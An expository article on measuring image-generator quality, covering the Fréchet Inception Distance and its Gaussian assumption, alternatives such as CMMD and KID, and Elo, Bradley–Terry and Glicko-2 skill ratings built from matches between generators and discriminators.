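# Skill Rating and Fréchet Inception Distance as Measures of Image Generator Quality

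## What a score for an image generator is supposed to measure

An image generator is a computer model that produces new images. Some generators start from random noise only, while others also take a class label (such as "malamute") or a written description, called a prompt. People who build generators need numbers to compare them, for instance to decide whether today's saved copy of a model is better than last week's, or which of two finished models to release. One such number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares summary statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real images. A skill rating, like a chess rating, is an estimate of a generator's strength based on its wins and losses, in this case in matches decided by a judge.

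Skill rating and Fréchet Inception Distance are both supposed to measure quality, but people use that word for at least four different properties, and a generator can have one without the others.

### GANs and diffusion models

The idea of setting a generator against a judge goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator so that it labels more images correctly, and the next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Both steps act on the same quantity:

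$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They also proved that the game has a single best outcome for the generator, in which its images follow the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, which is no better than guessing.

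Actual training runs stop short of this. One failure that matters a good deal for scoring is that the generator can collapse, producing the same image from many different values of z. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, traced this to the discriminator processing each image separately. If one image looks highly realistic, all outputs drift towards it, and nothing in the training signal pushes them apart. To address this, they let the discriminator compare the images within a batch.

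A diffusion model doesn't need a discriminator. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added random noise to training images over 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the picture remained. They trained a network to predict the noise in these noisy images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Generation is slow because every step runs the network again, but in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) found a way to produce good images 10 to 50 times faster.

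Many diffusion models that take a label or prompt also have a setting called the guidance scale, usually written w. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed, one network learns to predict the noise both with the label c and without it. When generating, the model combines the two predictions for the current noisy image z:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

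At w = 0, this is the prediction with the label. Larger values exaggerate the difference the label makes, so the image becomes more typical of that label. Individual images tend to look better, but the set becomes more uniform. Anyone can increase w after training without changing the model, so a score always applies to a generator at particular settings.

### Four meanings of "quality"

Fidelity is how closely single generated images resemble real ones. Diversity is how much of the variety of the real images the generated set covers. For generators that take a label or prompt, it also matters whether the image shows what the user asked for. Human preference is which of two images people choose, and their reasons need not involve realism. For example, someone may pick a glossy, saturated picture over a dull one that looks much more like a photograph.

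Suppose a generator is meant to produce photographs of the digits on house-number signs, and every image it makes is a convincing photograph of a seven. Its fidelity is excellent, but its diversity is poor because the other nine digits never appear. If it accepts labels, most of its images also fail to match them, since a request for a three produces a seven.

Which generator people prefer depends on how they compare the images. If people saw one of these sevens next to a smudged four from a generator that covers all ten digits, most would presumably choose the seven, and they would do the same with each later pair. But someone who saw a hundred images from each generator side by side would immediately notice that the one producing these sevens lacks variety.

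Which generator is better overall depends on the use. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) pointed out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a single plausible image may be enough for some kinds of image reconstruction, whereas a model for compressing images has to allow for every plausible image. Ho and Salimans worried about the loss of diversity in deployed models because the parts of the data that disappear may be the under-represented ones.

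### Why looking at the images does not settle it

A single image contains no information about a generator's diversity. It is also weak evidence about fidelity, because both good and bad generators sometimes produce unrepresentative images. Looking at more images helps, but less than one might hope.

Theis and colleagues considered a lookup table, a program that stores training images and returns one at random. Its outputs are convincing because they are real photographs, but the program has learned nothing. The usual safeguard is to show each generated image next to the most similar training image. They tested this safeguard on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, measuring similarity pixel by pixel. In their examples, shifting an image by two pixels barely changed how it looked but changed which training image was nearest. A program that stored slightly shifted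 copies would therefore pass this check. It is even harder to tell by eye that a generator covers only a small fraction of the plausible images, because a person can view only a tiny share of its possible outputs.

How well a generator fools people also depends on how practised they are at spotting generated images. Salimans and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to say whether images were real or generated. On CIFAR-10, the workers misjudged 21.3% of the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%. But the results changed drastically when the workers got feedback on their mistakes, because they learned where to look for flaws. Even a generator that always fooled people might not produce diverse images. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) notes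 that the test may favour models that concentrate on a limited part of the data, as the generator of perfect sevens does.

### Why not use likelihood?

The standard statistical way to judge a model of data is to compute the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to real images it has not trained on. In principle, the generator that produces only sevens should score very poorly, because it would assign almost no probability to a real image of a three.

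This calculation can't be done for GANs, because a GAN produces images without giving an explicit probability for any of them. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used a Parzen window estimate, which places a small bell curve around each generated image and computes the probability of test images under the sum of the curves. They warned that the method performs poorly on high-dimensional data, and Theis and colleagues later showed that it can rank a crude model above real images. On MNIST, where higher is better, samples from a model based on clustering scored 313 and real images scored 243.

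Where likelihood can be computed, it may still reveal little about how the images look. Theis and colleagues gave a short argument for this. Let p be an excellent model and q be white noise, and build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q the other 99%. For any image x,

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \;\geq\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The penalty, log 100, is about 4.61, while the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore nearly as high as the excellent model's, even though 99 of every 100 images it produces are static. The lookup table, by contrast, produces flawless images but has a terrible likelihood on new photographs.

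These models are contrived, but trained models show a milder version of the same thing. Ho and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with two objectives. They measured FID and bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of each pixel. Lower is better for both. The objective closer to likelihood gave at most 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51. The simplified objective gave a slightly worse 3.75 bits per dimension but a much better FID of 3.17.

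Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, compared two existing diffusion models on the same dataset and found a similar pattern:

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| VDM, designed for likelihood | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM, designed for image quality | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| EDM for the noisier steps, VDM for the rest | 2.63 | 2.01 |

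The last row is the interesting one. Handing over to VDM when only a little noise remained was enough to gain all of its advantage in likelihood, and the FID did not suffer. Most of the gap in likelihood must then have come from fine pixel statistics that viewers can hardly perceive. (This evidence uses FID as a stand-in for appearance, which is itself open to question. The mixture argument does not depend on it.)

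### The classifier score

Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic alternative that needs only the generated images and an image classifier. For each image x the classifier outputs probabilities p(y|x) over the possible classes y. These should concentrate on one class if the image shows something recognisable. Their average over all images, p(y), should be spread out if the set is varied. The score is

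$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. With the Inception network as classifier this is the Inception Score; with any other classifier it is the equivalent classifier score. It runs from 1 up to the number of classes, and higher is better.

The generator of sevens gets 1, the worst possible score, because every image has the same class probabilities as the average. Ten stored photographs, one of each digit, would get close to the maximum of 10. Borji (2021) makes the same criticism of the Inception Score in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, an update of the earlier survey, noting that a model that memorises one example per class does very well. The score does not measure variety within a class or compare the generated images with real ones.

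Two reasonable scores can diverge widely as the guidance scale changes. Ho and Salimans took one trained model, generating images at 64 by 64 pixels, and raised the guidance scale w from 0.1 to 4. The Inception Score improved from 66 to 260, while FID got much worse, rising from 1.55 to 26.22. This happened because each image looked more like a good example of its class, but the images varied less. Variety also falls in text-to-image models. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), two measures of diversity fell for Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the guidance scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Someone who wants one striking picture would choose a different setting from someone who wants a faithful sample of the world, and each could cite a score in support.

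### The datasets, and two ways of scoring

Three collections of real images recur in comparisons of generators. The example with the sevens comes from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, assembled more than 600,000 labelled digits from Google Street View photographs. In the single-digit version, each is a 32-by-32-pixel crop. They divided the digits into 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 easier extra examples. The digits fall into only ten classes but differ widely in font, colour and lighting, so even generators that make only sevens can differ in diversity.

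ImageNet is a much broader collection of labelled photographs, and work on generators mostly uses a version with 1,000 classes. The Inception network also learned to classify images from ImageNet. MS-COCO consists of everyday scenes with people, animals and common objects. It suits generators that take prompts because each training and validation image has five captions, which people wrote independently, according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) lists 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images.

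FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a reference set of real images. A skill rating measures how well a generator does against judges. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) applied such ratings to image generators, using discriminators from GANs as judges. Other skill ratings use human judges. If the reference set contains all ten digits, the nine missing digits should count against a generator that produces only sevens, but a judge who sees one image at a time may never notice that they are missing.

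## Fréchet Inception Distance: comparing means and covariances of features

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The paper was mostly about making GAN training more stable by giving the generator and the discriminator different learning rates, and they needed a number to compare their training runs. They criticized the Inception Score because its calculation doesn't involve any real images.

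The Fréchet Inception Distance is based on the fact that two probability distributions are the same if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. These functions are usually polynomials, so one would compare the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Heusel and colleagues used only the first two powers "for practical reasons", which means comparing the mean and the covariance. They also replaced the raw pixels with features from a neural network so that the distance would reflect visual content.

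### From images to features

The network is Inception-v3, the classifier that the Inception Score also uses, trained on roughly a million photographs. Near its end, a pooling layer outputs 2,048 numbers per image. Each number is the strength of the network's response to some visual pattern, averaged over the whole image. FID uses these numbers as the image's features, rather than the class scores that one more layer computes from them.

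The computation has four steps:

1. Pass the reference set of real images through Inception-v3 and keep the features. Heusel and colleagues used the entire training set.
2. Generate a large number of images (50,000 in their case) and do the same with them.
3. For each set, compute the mean μ, a list of 2,048 averages, and the covariance Σ, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together.
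4. Insert both means and both covariances into the formula for the Fréchet distance, with r for real and g for generated:

$$FD = |\mu_r - \mu_g|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The score depends only on the 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances of each image set's features.

### What the terms measure

The first term adds up the squared differences between the means, feature by feature. If a feature responds to fur, and the generated animals have less fur on average than the real ones, that difference adds to this term.

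The second term compares the spreads. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σr) is the total variance of the real features. The square root of ΣrΣg is a matrix that gives ΣrΣg when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, this root is Σr, and the term is zero. With one feature, the term is σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, or (σr − σg)², the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

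With more than one feature, correlations also matter. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is +0.6 in the real images and −0.6 in the generated ones. Neither feature differs between the sets when examined alone, but the Fréchet distance is 0.8 because the correlations differ.

### Why this is a distance between Gaussians

The formula is the solution to a matching problem. Pair up the real feature vectors X with the generated feature vectors Y and calculate the average squared distance between partners. Some pairings give a lower average than others, and the lowest possible average is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. One can think of it as the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another, when moving a point costs the square of the distance. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the construction to a 1957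 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. (Fréchet's name is also attached to a distance between curves, which plays no role in FID.)

With a single feature, the result takes only a few lines. Multiplying out the average squared distance gives

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_g$$

where ρ is the correlation between partners. The means and standard deviations don't depend on the pairing, so the cheapest pairing is the one with the highest ρ. A correlation of 1 requires Y to be a straight-line function of X, namely

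$$Y = \mu_g + \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_r}(X - \mu_r)$$

If X is Gaussian, this Y is also Gaussian, with the right mean and standard deviation. The pairing is therefore allowed, and the average squared difference between X and Y is (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)².

The same argument works for 2,048 features, with matrices in place of numbers. We maximise the trace of the covariance between partners, and its largest possible value for given covariances Σr and Σg is Tr((ΣrΣg)^½). Dowson and Landau published this version in 1982. People report the squared distance as FID, without taking a final square root.

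If the features are not Gaussian, the straight-line function still produces the right mean and spread, but usually the wrong shape. When the shape is wrong, the correlation can't reach 1, and the true distance is larger than the formula's value. Wu cites a 1990 proof by Gelbrich that the formula is a lower bound for any two distributions with the given means and covariances. Apart from small-sample error, a large FID therefore guarantees that the two sets of features differ, but they may also differ when FID is near zero.

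### Examples with a single feature

Write N(m, v) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v.

| Real feature | Generated feature | Squared difference of means | Squared difference of standard deviations | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 2.25) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +1 or −1, equal chance | N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
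| +1 or −1, equal chance | always +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The generator N(0.5, 1) has the right amount of variety but is off-centre. N(0, 0.25) is centred correctly but has only half the spread, as a generator with poor diversity might, while N(0, 2.25) is too spread out. All three score 0.25, so one cannot tell from the score which problem a generator has.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, points out that FID stays the same if the real and generated sets are swapped, so it can't show whether the generated set varies too little or too much. This is a problem when tuning the guidance scale. In Chen's tests of a diffusion model on ImageNet, the features were too scattered at low guidance and too concentrated at high guidance. FID alone would show that both settings were off, but not that they needed opposite corrections.

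The distance of zero is more worrying. A feature that is always +1 or −1 has a very different distribution from one that follows a bell curve around 0, but both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives a distance of zero. The pairing with the smallest average squared difference matches every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1, which gives a true squared distance of about 0.40.

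In the last row, +1 and −1 could stand for two classes of image, one of which the generator never produces. Dropping a class moves the mean and shrinks the spread, and both changes add to the distance.

Shifts in the mean and changes in spread also occur together in real comparisons. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, calculated how much each direction in feature space contributes to the FID. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from MS-COCO and found an FID of 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of that distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images were shifted towards the simple end by about 0.7 standard deviations. The next largest contribution, 3.8%, came from a direction mainly about brightness, weather and indoor versus outdoor settings. The means coincided in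 this direction, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

### Distortions and missing classes

To check that FID behaves sensibly, Heusel and colleagues damaged real images by known amounts. They used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and computed the reference statistics from all of it. Then they took 50,000 of the images at random and applied one of six distortions at increasing strength:

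- **Gaussian noise:** they mixed random noise into the image, with a weight of 25%, 50% or 75%.
- **Blur:** they smoothed the image with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 1, 2 or 4.
- **Black rectangles:** they placed five at random positions and made them larger at each level.
- **Swirl:** they twisted the middle of the image into a spiral.
- **Salt and pepper noise:** they turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white.
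- **Contamination:** they replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs.

FID increased with every step of every distortion. For comparison, the Inception Score was converted into a distance that should also rise as the images get worse. That distance fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

Unlike the other tests, the contamination test uses good photographs as the replacement images. FID rose because they weren't photographs of faces. FID measures resemblance to a particular reference set, so even a flawless image can worsen the score. By contrast, a mixture of ImageNet photographs would have a high Inception Score.

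Heusel and colleagues also showed samples from GANs trained on CelebA at FIDs from 500 down to 3, and they used the score to decide when to stop training. They described FID as consistent with human judgement, but the distortion tests are fairly weak evidence for that, because a face behind black rectangles is obviously worse than one without them. Generators are harder to compare when their flaws are subtler or of different kinds.

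In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested whether FID detects missing variety. They split a dataset of real images in two, using one part as the reference set and the other in place of a generator's output. From the second part, they kept only images from the first k of ten classes, increasing k from 1 to 10, and drew 50 random subsamples at each k. Because every image was real, fidelity was perfect throughout and only diversity changed. FID depended heavily on how many classes were missing, so a generator that produced only perfect images of the digit seven would score badly.

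Lucic and colleagues noted that FID also detects a lack of variety within a class, which the Inception Score misses. But FID doesn't detect copying, so a "memory GAN" that stores all the training images would score perfectly, like the lookup table of Theis and colleagues.

FID is more useful than the Inception Score because it is sensitive to both fidelity and diversity. But *CADMA* (2026) notes that when one generator has a lower FID than another, it is unclear whether the difference comes from fidelity, diversity or both. FID has still remained the dominant benchmark for image generation.

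### The features are not Gaussian

The derivation assumes Gaussian features, but Inception features clearly aren't. The network sets negative responses to zero before averaging them. According to *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021), the resulting features are never negative and have a spike near 0, whereas a Gaussian is symmetric and extends in both directions.

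Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Rethinking FID* that the network's purpose makes Gaussian features unlikely. Inception-v3 separates 1,000 classes with a single linear layer on top of these features. If it does this well, the features should form at least 1,000 clusters, while a Gaussian has only one. The researchers also tested the features of 30,000 images from MS-COCO, a standard reference set for text-to-image models. Three standard tests rejected normality with p-values of zero to machine precision (*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, 2024). One of these tests measures how heavy the tails are, and its result was 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for Gaussian features.

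With 30,000 images, even a small departure from normality would fail such tests, so the p-values alone don't show that the departure matters. Jayasumana and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which it does. The reference was a round two-dimensional Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction. They compared it with a mixture of four Gaussians centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). Moving the centres outwards increases the variance by λ²/2 in each direction, so they reduced each component's variance to σ² − λ²/2 to compensate. As λ grew, the single round cloud split into four clumps, but the mean and covariance never changed, so the Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0.

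This can also happen with real feature statistics. Chen took the mean and covariance of Inception features from CIFAR-10 and built an artificial two-peaked distribution that matched them. With 25,000 samples, this distribution had an FID of 2.00 against the real features, compared with 1.99 for a different sample of real features.

Chen then did something similar with actual images. Starting from random noise, an optimiser adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise to a person. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference set got 58.6. (The real photographs scored so poorly because 512 images are far too few for a reliable covariance. The noise avoided this penalty because the optimiser aimed directly at the reference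 set's own statistics.)

These examples prove that FID can be badly wrong, but each had to be designed. There is no particular reason to expect a generator trained on photographs in the ordinary way to match the mean and covariance while getting everything else wrong. FID remains a valid comparison of means and covariances whatever the shape of the features, but non-Gaussian features undermine its interpretation as a full distance between the two sets. Whether this often changes which generator ranks higher is an empirical question.

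### CMMD and the evidence from human raters

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD that makes no assumption about the shape of the features. It differs from FID in two ways. The features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, and the distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

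Here x and x' are the features of two real images, y and y' are those of two generated images, and the kernel k measures how similar two feature vectors are. CMMD uses the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{|x-y|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with σ = 10. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is therefore the average similarity within the real set, plus the average similarity within the generated set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets follow the same distribution, the terms cancel. CMMD multiplies the result by 1,000 to make the numbers easier to read, and lower is better.

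With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When the feature that is always +1 or −1 is compared with N(0, 1), MMD with σ = 1 is about 0.044, while the Fréchet formula gives 0. In the experiment with four clumps, MMD rose steadily as the clumps moved apart. MMD is also faster to compute. For 30,000 images, Jayasumana and colleagues measured about 0.07 seconds for MMD and 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance, excluding feature extraction.

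They then compared both measures with human judgement, using Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its images over several iterations. One version ran in full, with 24 iterations for the basic image and 8 to increase its resolution. The other stopped early, after 20 and 3 iterations. Both versions used the same random seeds, so each pair of images had the same content and raters could concentrate on how good the images looked. Three raters judged the pair for each of 1,633 prompts, and a version won if at least two chose it.

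| | Full Muse | Muse stopped early | Better according to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won with human raters | 92.5% | 6.9% | Full |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 | Stopped early |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 | Stopped early |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 | Full |

People almost always preferred the full version of Muse to the early-stopped one, but FID ranked the early-stopped version higher. This is a striking failure, though it concerns a single model at two settings. Jayasumana and colleagues had found that every early-stopped version of Muse had a better FID than the full one, so they were testing a case where FID already looked suspicious.

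They found similar reversals when they damaged images in a less obvious way than noise or blur. VQGAN encodes an image as a grid of discrete codes, from which a decoder can rebuild it. They gave each code a 0.2 probability of being replaced by a random one, then rebuilt the images, which were visibly distorted. FID nevertheless improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. So the result of Heusel and colleagues doesn't extend to all distortions.

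In another test, they followed the last five of 100 denoising iterations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CMMD improved throughout, but FID got worse in the last two. Lee and Kim found a related pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but explained it by a change in image content rather than by FID's insensitivity to quality. When they increased the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, FID on MS-COCO rose, even though earlier work had found that more steps improve ImageReward, an automatic score meant to predict human preference. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from the single direction that separates cluttered scenes from simple ones. With more steps, the generator moved further towards tidy pictures of one subject, while MS-COCO contains many cluttered scenes. The rise in FID correctly reflected that the images had become less like the reference set, but a single distance to that set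 can't also show that they had improved by ImageReward.

The table suggests that the Gaussian assumption isn't the cause of the result with Muse. KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, is also an MMD and doesn't assume Gaussian features, yet its result was wrong in the same way as FID's. KID has a simpler kernel than CMMD, but it uses the same Inception network as FID. CMMD changed both the network and the distance, so we can't tell from its success which change was responsible. Across a much larger collection of generators, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment*, found that Fréchet and kernel distances rank models almost identically, and they consider either a sensible choice as long as the feature network is good.

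## Skill rating: inferring strength from match results

A skill rating needs only players, matches and a rule for turning results into numbers, usually one that comes from chess. Unlike FID, it doesn't need a feature network.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Each player has a single number, the rating. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a match between them is

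$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. Without draws, the expected score is simply the probability of winning. It depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The number 400 is a convention. The federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explains that Elo chose the scale so that a player rated one class above an opponent wins about three times out of four.

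After each match, both ratings move. If A's actual score was S_A, the new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where K, often 16 or 32, sets how strongly one result counts. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so a win earns 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, while a loss costs only about 8. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

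Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that each update under this rule is one step of gradient descent. The step moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the observed result more probable under the formula.

### Bradley–Terry: the same curve fitted to all results at once

Elo uses each result once and then discards it. The Bradley–Terry model keeps the whole record and looks for the ratings that explain it best. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Each player i has a positive strength θ_i, and

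$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

With θ = 10^(R/400), this is exactly Elo's formula. The fitted strengths are those that give the observed results the highest probability. There is no closed formula for them, but a simple iteration works. *RankJudge* (2026), which rates language models as judges by matching them against test questions, uses this one:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_k n_{ik}/(\theta_i + \theta_k)}$$

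Here w_i is the number of matches that player i has won, and n_ik is the number that i and k have played against each other. One starts with arbitrary strengths and repeats the step for every player until the values stop changing. At that point, multiplying out the equation gives

$$\sum_k n_{ik}\,\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_k} = w_i$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for player i. So each player's predicted and actual total wins are equal, although the results of individual pairings may still differ from the predictions.

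The method breaks down for a player who has won every match, because a higher rating would always fit the results slightly better. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) keeps the ratings finite by subtracting a small penalty for extreme ratings from the quantity it maximises. The method also can't compare two groups of players that never play each other, because the results contain no information about which group is stronger.

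Ratings from few matches are very uncertain. If a player wins 60 of 100 matches against one opponent, the estimated rating lead is 400 log₁₀(60/40), or 70 points. The standard error is about 35 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 1 to 140 points.

### Glicko-2: rating, deviation and volatility

Elo's update takes no account of this uncertainty. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it the system's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko-2 therefore stores three numbers for each player:

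- The **rating** is the best estimate of the player's strength, and starts at 1500.
- The **rating deviation** (RD) is the standard deviation of that estimate. It starts at 350 and shrinks as results come in. A player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between 1402 and 1598.
- The **volatility** describes how erratic the player's results are. It starts at 0.06 and rises when results keep contradicting the rating, which makes the next changes larger.

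The system processes matches in batches called rating periods. It works on a rescaled axis, where μ is the rating minus 1500, φ is the deviation, and both are in units of 173.7 points. After a period with results s_j against opponents j, the update is

$$\frac{1}{\varphi'^2} = \frac{1}{\varphi^2 + \sigma^2} + \sum_j g_j^2 E_j(1 - E_j), \qquad \mu' = \mu + \varphi'^2 \sum_j g_j\,(s_j - E_j)$$

where σ is the updated volatility, E_j is the expected score, and g_j = 1/√(1 + 3φ_j²/π²) is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as the opponent's deviation grows. Apart from that weight, the second equation is Elo's rule with a K that depends on how uncertain the player's rating is.

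The difference from Elo is large. A newcomer (1500, RD 350) who beats an established player (1500, RD 50) gains about 175 points. An established player gains only about 7 points for beating another with the same rating and RD, and 5 for beating a newcomer, because the newcomer's true strength is largely unknown.

Much of this system exists because players' skill changes over time. A chess player may improve over the summer, so Glicko-2 increases the deviation of anyone who has not played for a while. A saved copy of a neural network does not change, and Olsson and colleagues switched this feature off when they applied Glicko-2 to image generators.

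### A match between a generator and a discriminator

Each match in the tournaments is between one generator and one discriminator. The discriminator receives a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and outputs for each image x a probability D(x) that it is real. The generator wins an image if the discriminator misclassifies it, meaning D(x) ≥ 0.5 for a generated image or D(x) ≤ 0.5 for a real one. The generator's win rate in the match is the share of the images in both batches that it wins.

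A generator gets credit when the discriminator misjudges a real photograph, even though the generator didn't produce it, because this keeps a discriminator from winning by calling every image fake. If the batch contained only generated images, a discriminator using that strategy would never lose and would end up with the highest possible rating. With equal numbers of real and generated images, it gets every real image wrong and scores 50%, the same as guessing.

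With equal numbers of real and generated images, the generator's win rate is (f + m)/2, where f is the share of generated images that the discriminator classifies as real and m is the share of real images that it classifies as fake. If the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, then f = 1 − m apart from chance variation, and the win rate is 50% against any discriminator.

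A generator can have a higher win rate than a player that submits real photographs, though not necessarily because it is better. For example, if a discriminator accepts 80% of real house-number photographs but 95% of clean, well-lit sevens, a generator that produces only perfect sevens has a win rate of (0.95 + 0.20)/2, or 57.5%. A player that submits real photographs has a win rate of 50%. Olsson and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with matches in which the discriminator judges whole batches instead of single images.

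Discriminators receive ratings too, although the goal is to compare generators. Generators never play each other, so they can only be compared through shared discriminators or a longer chain of matches. Fooling a discriminator that few other generators can fool is stronger evidence of skill than fooling one that accepts almost anything, so the calculation must also estimate the discriminators' strength to account for this difference.

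Any model that produces images can play as a generator, even if it isn't a GAN. Olsson and colleagues included PixelCNN++, which builds an image pixel by pixel and has no discriminator. They also entered only the generators of two GANs, because those GANs' discriminators needed a class label for each image and the other players' images had none. A person could also play as a discriminator and receive a rating.

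It is unclear whether a discriminator can judge such foreign images well. Training does not force it to reject unfamiliar images, so it may classify an image as either real or fake if the image resembles neither the real ones nor those from the generator it trained with. Olsson and colleagues offer experimental evidence that discriminators judge foreign images well in practice, but no theory of when to expect this.

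### GAM, an earlier contest between two GANs

Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, had already made GANs compete. Their generative adversarial metric (GAM) takes two trained GANs and swaps the discriminators, so that D₁ judges the images of G₂ and D₂ judges those of G₁. With ε for the discriminator's error rate, they compute two ratios:

$$r_{sample} = \frac{\epsilon(D_1(G_2(z)))}{\epsilon(D_2(G_1(z)))}, \qquad r_{test} = \frac{\epsilon(D_1(x_{test}))}{\epsilon(D_2(x_{test}))}$$

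The first GAN wins if r_sample is below 1, and the second wins if it is above 1. A ratio below 1 means that the first GAN's generator fools the opposing discriminator more often than the second's does. A win counts only if r_test is close to 1, meaning that the two discriminators do about equally well on real test images. Otherwise the match is a tie, because a generator may have won only by facing the weaker discriminator.

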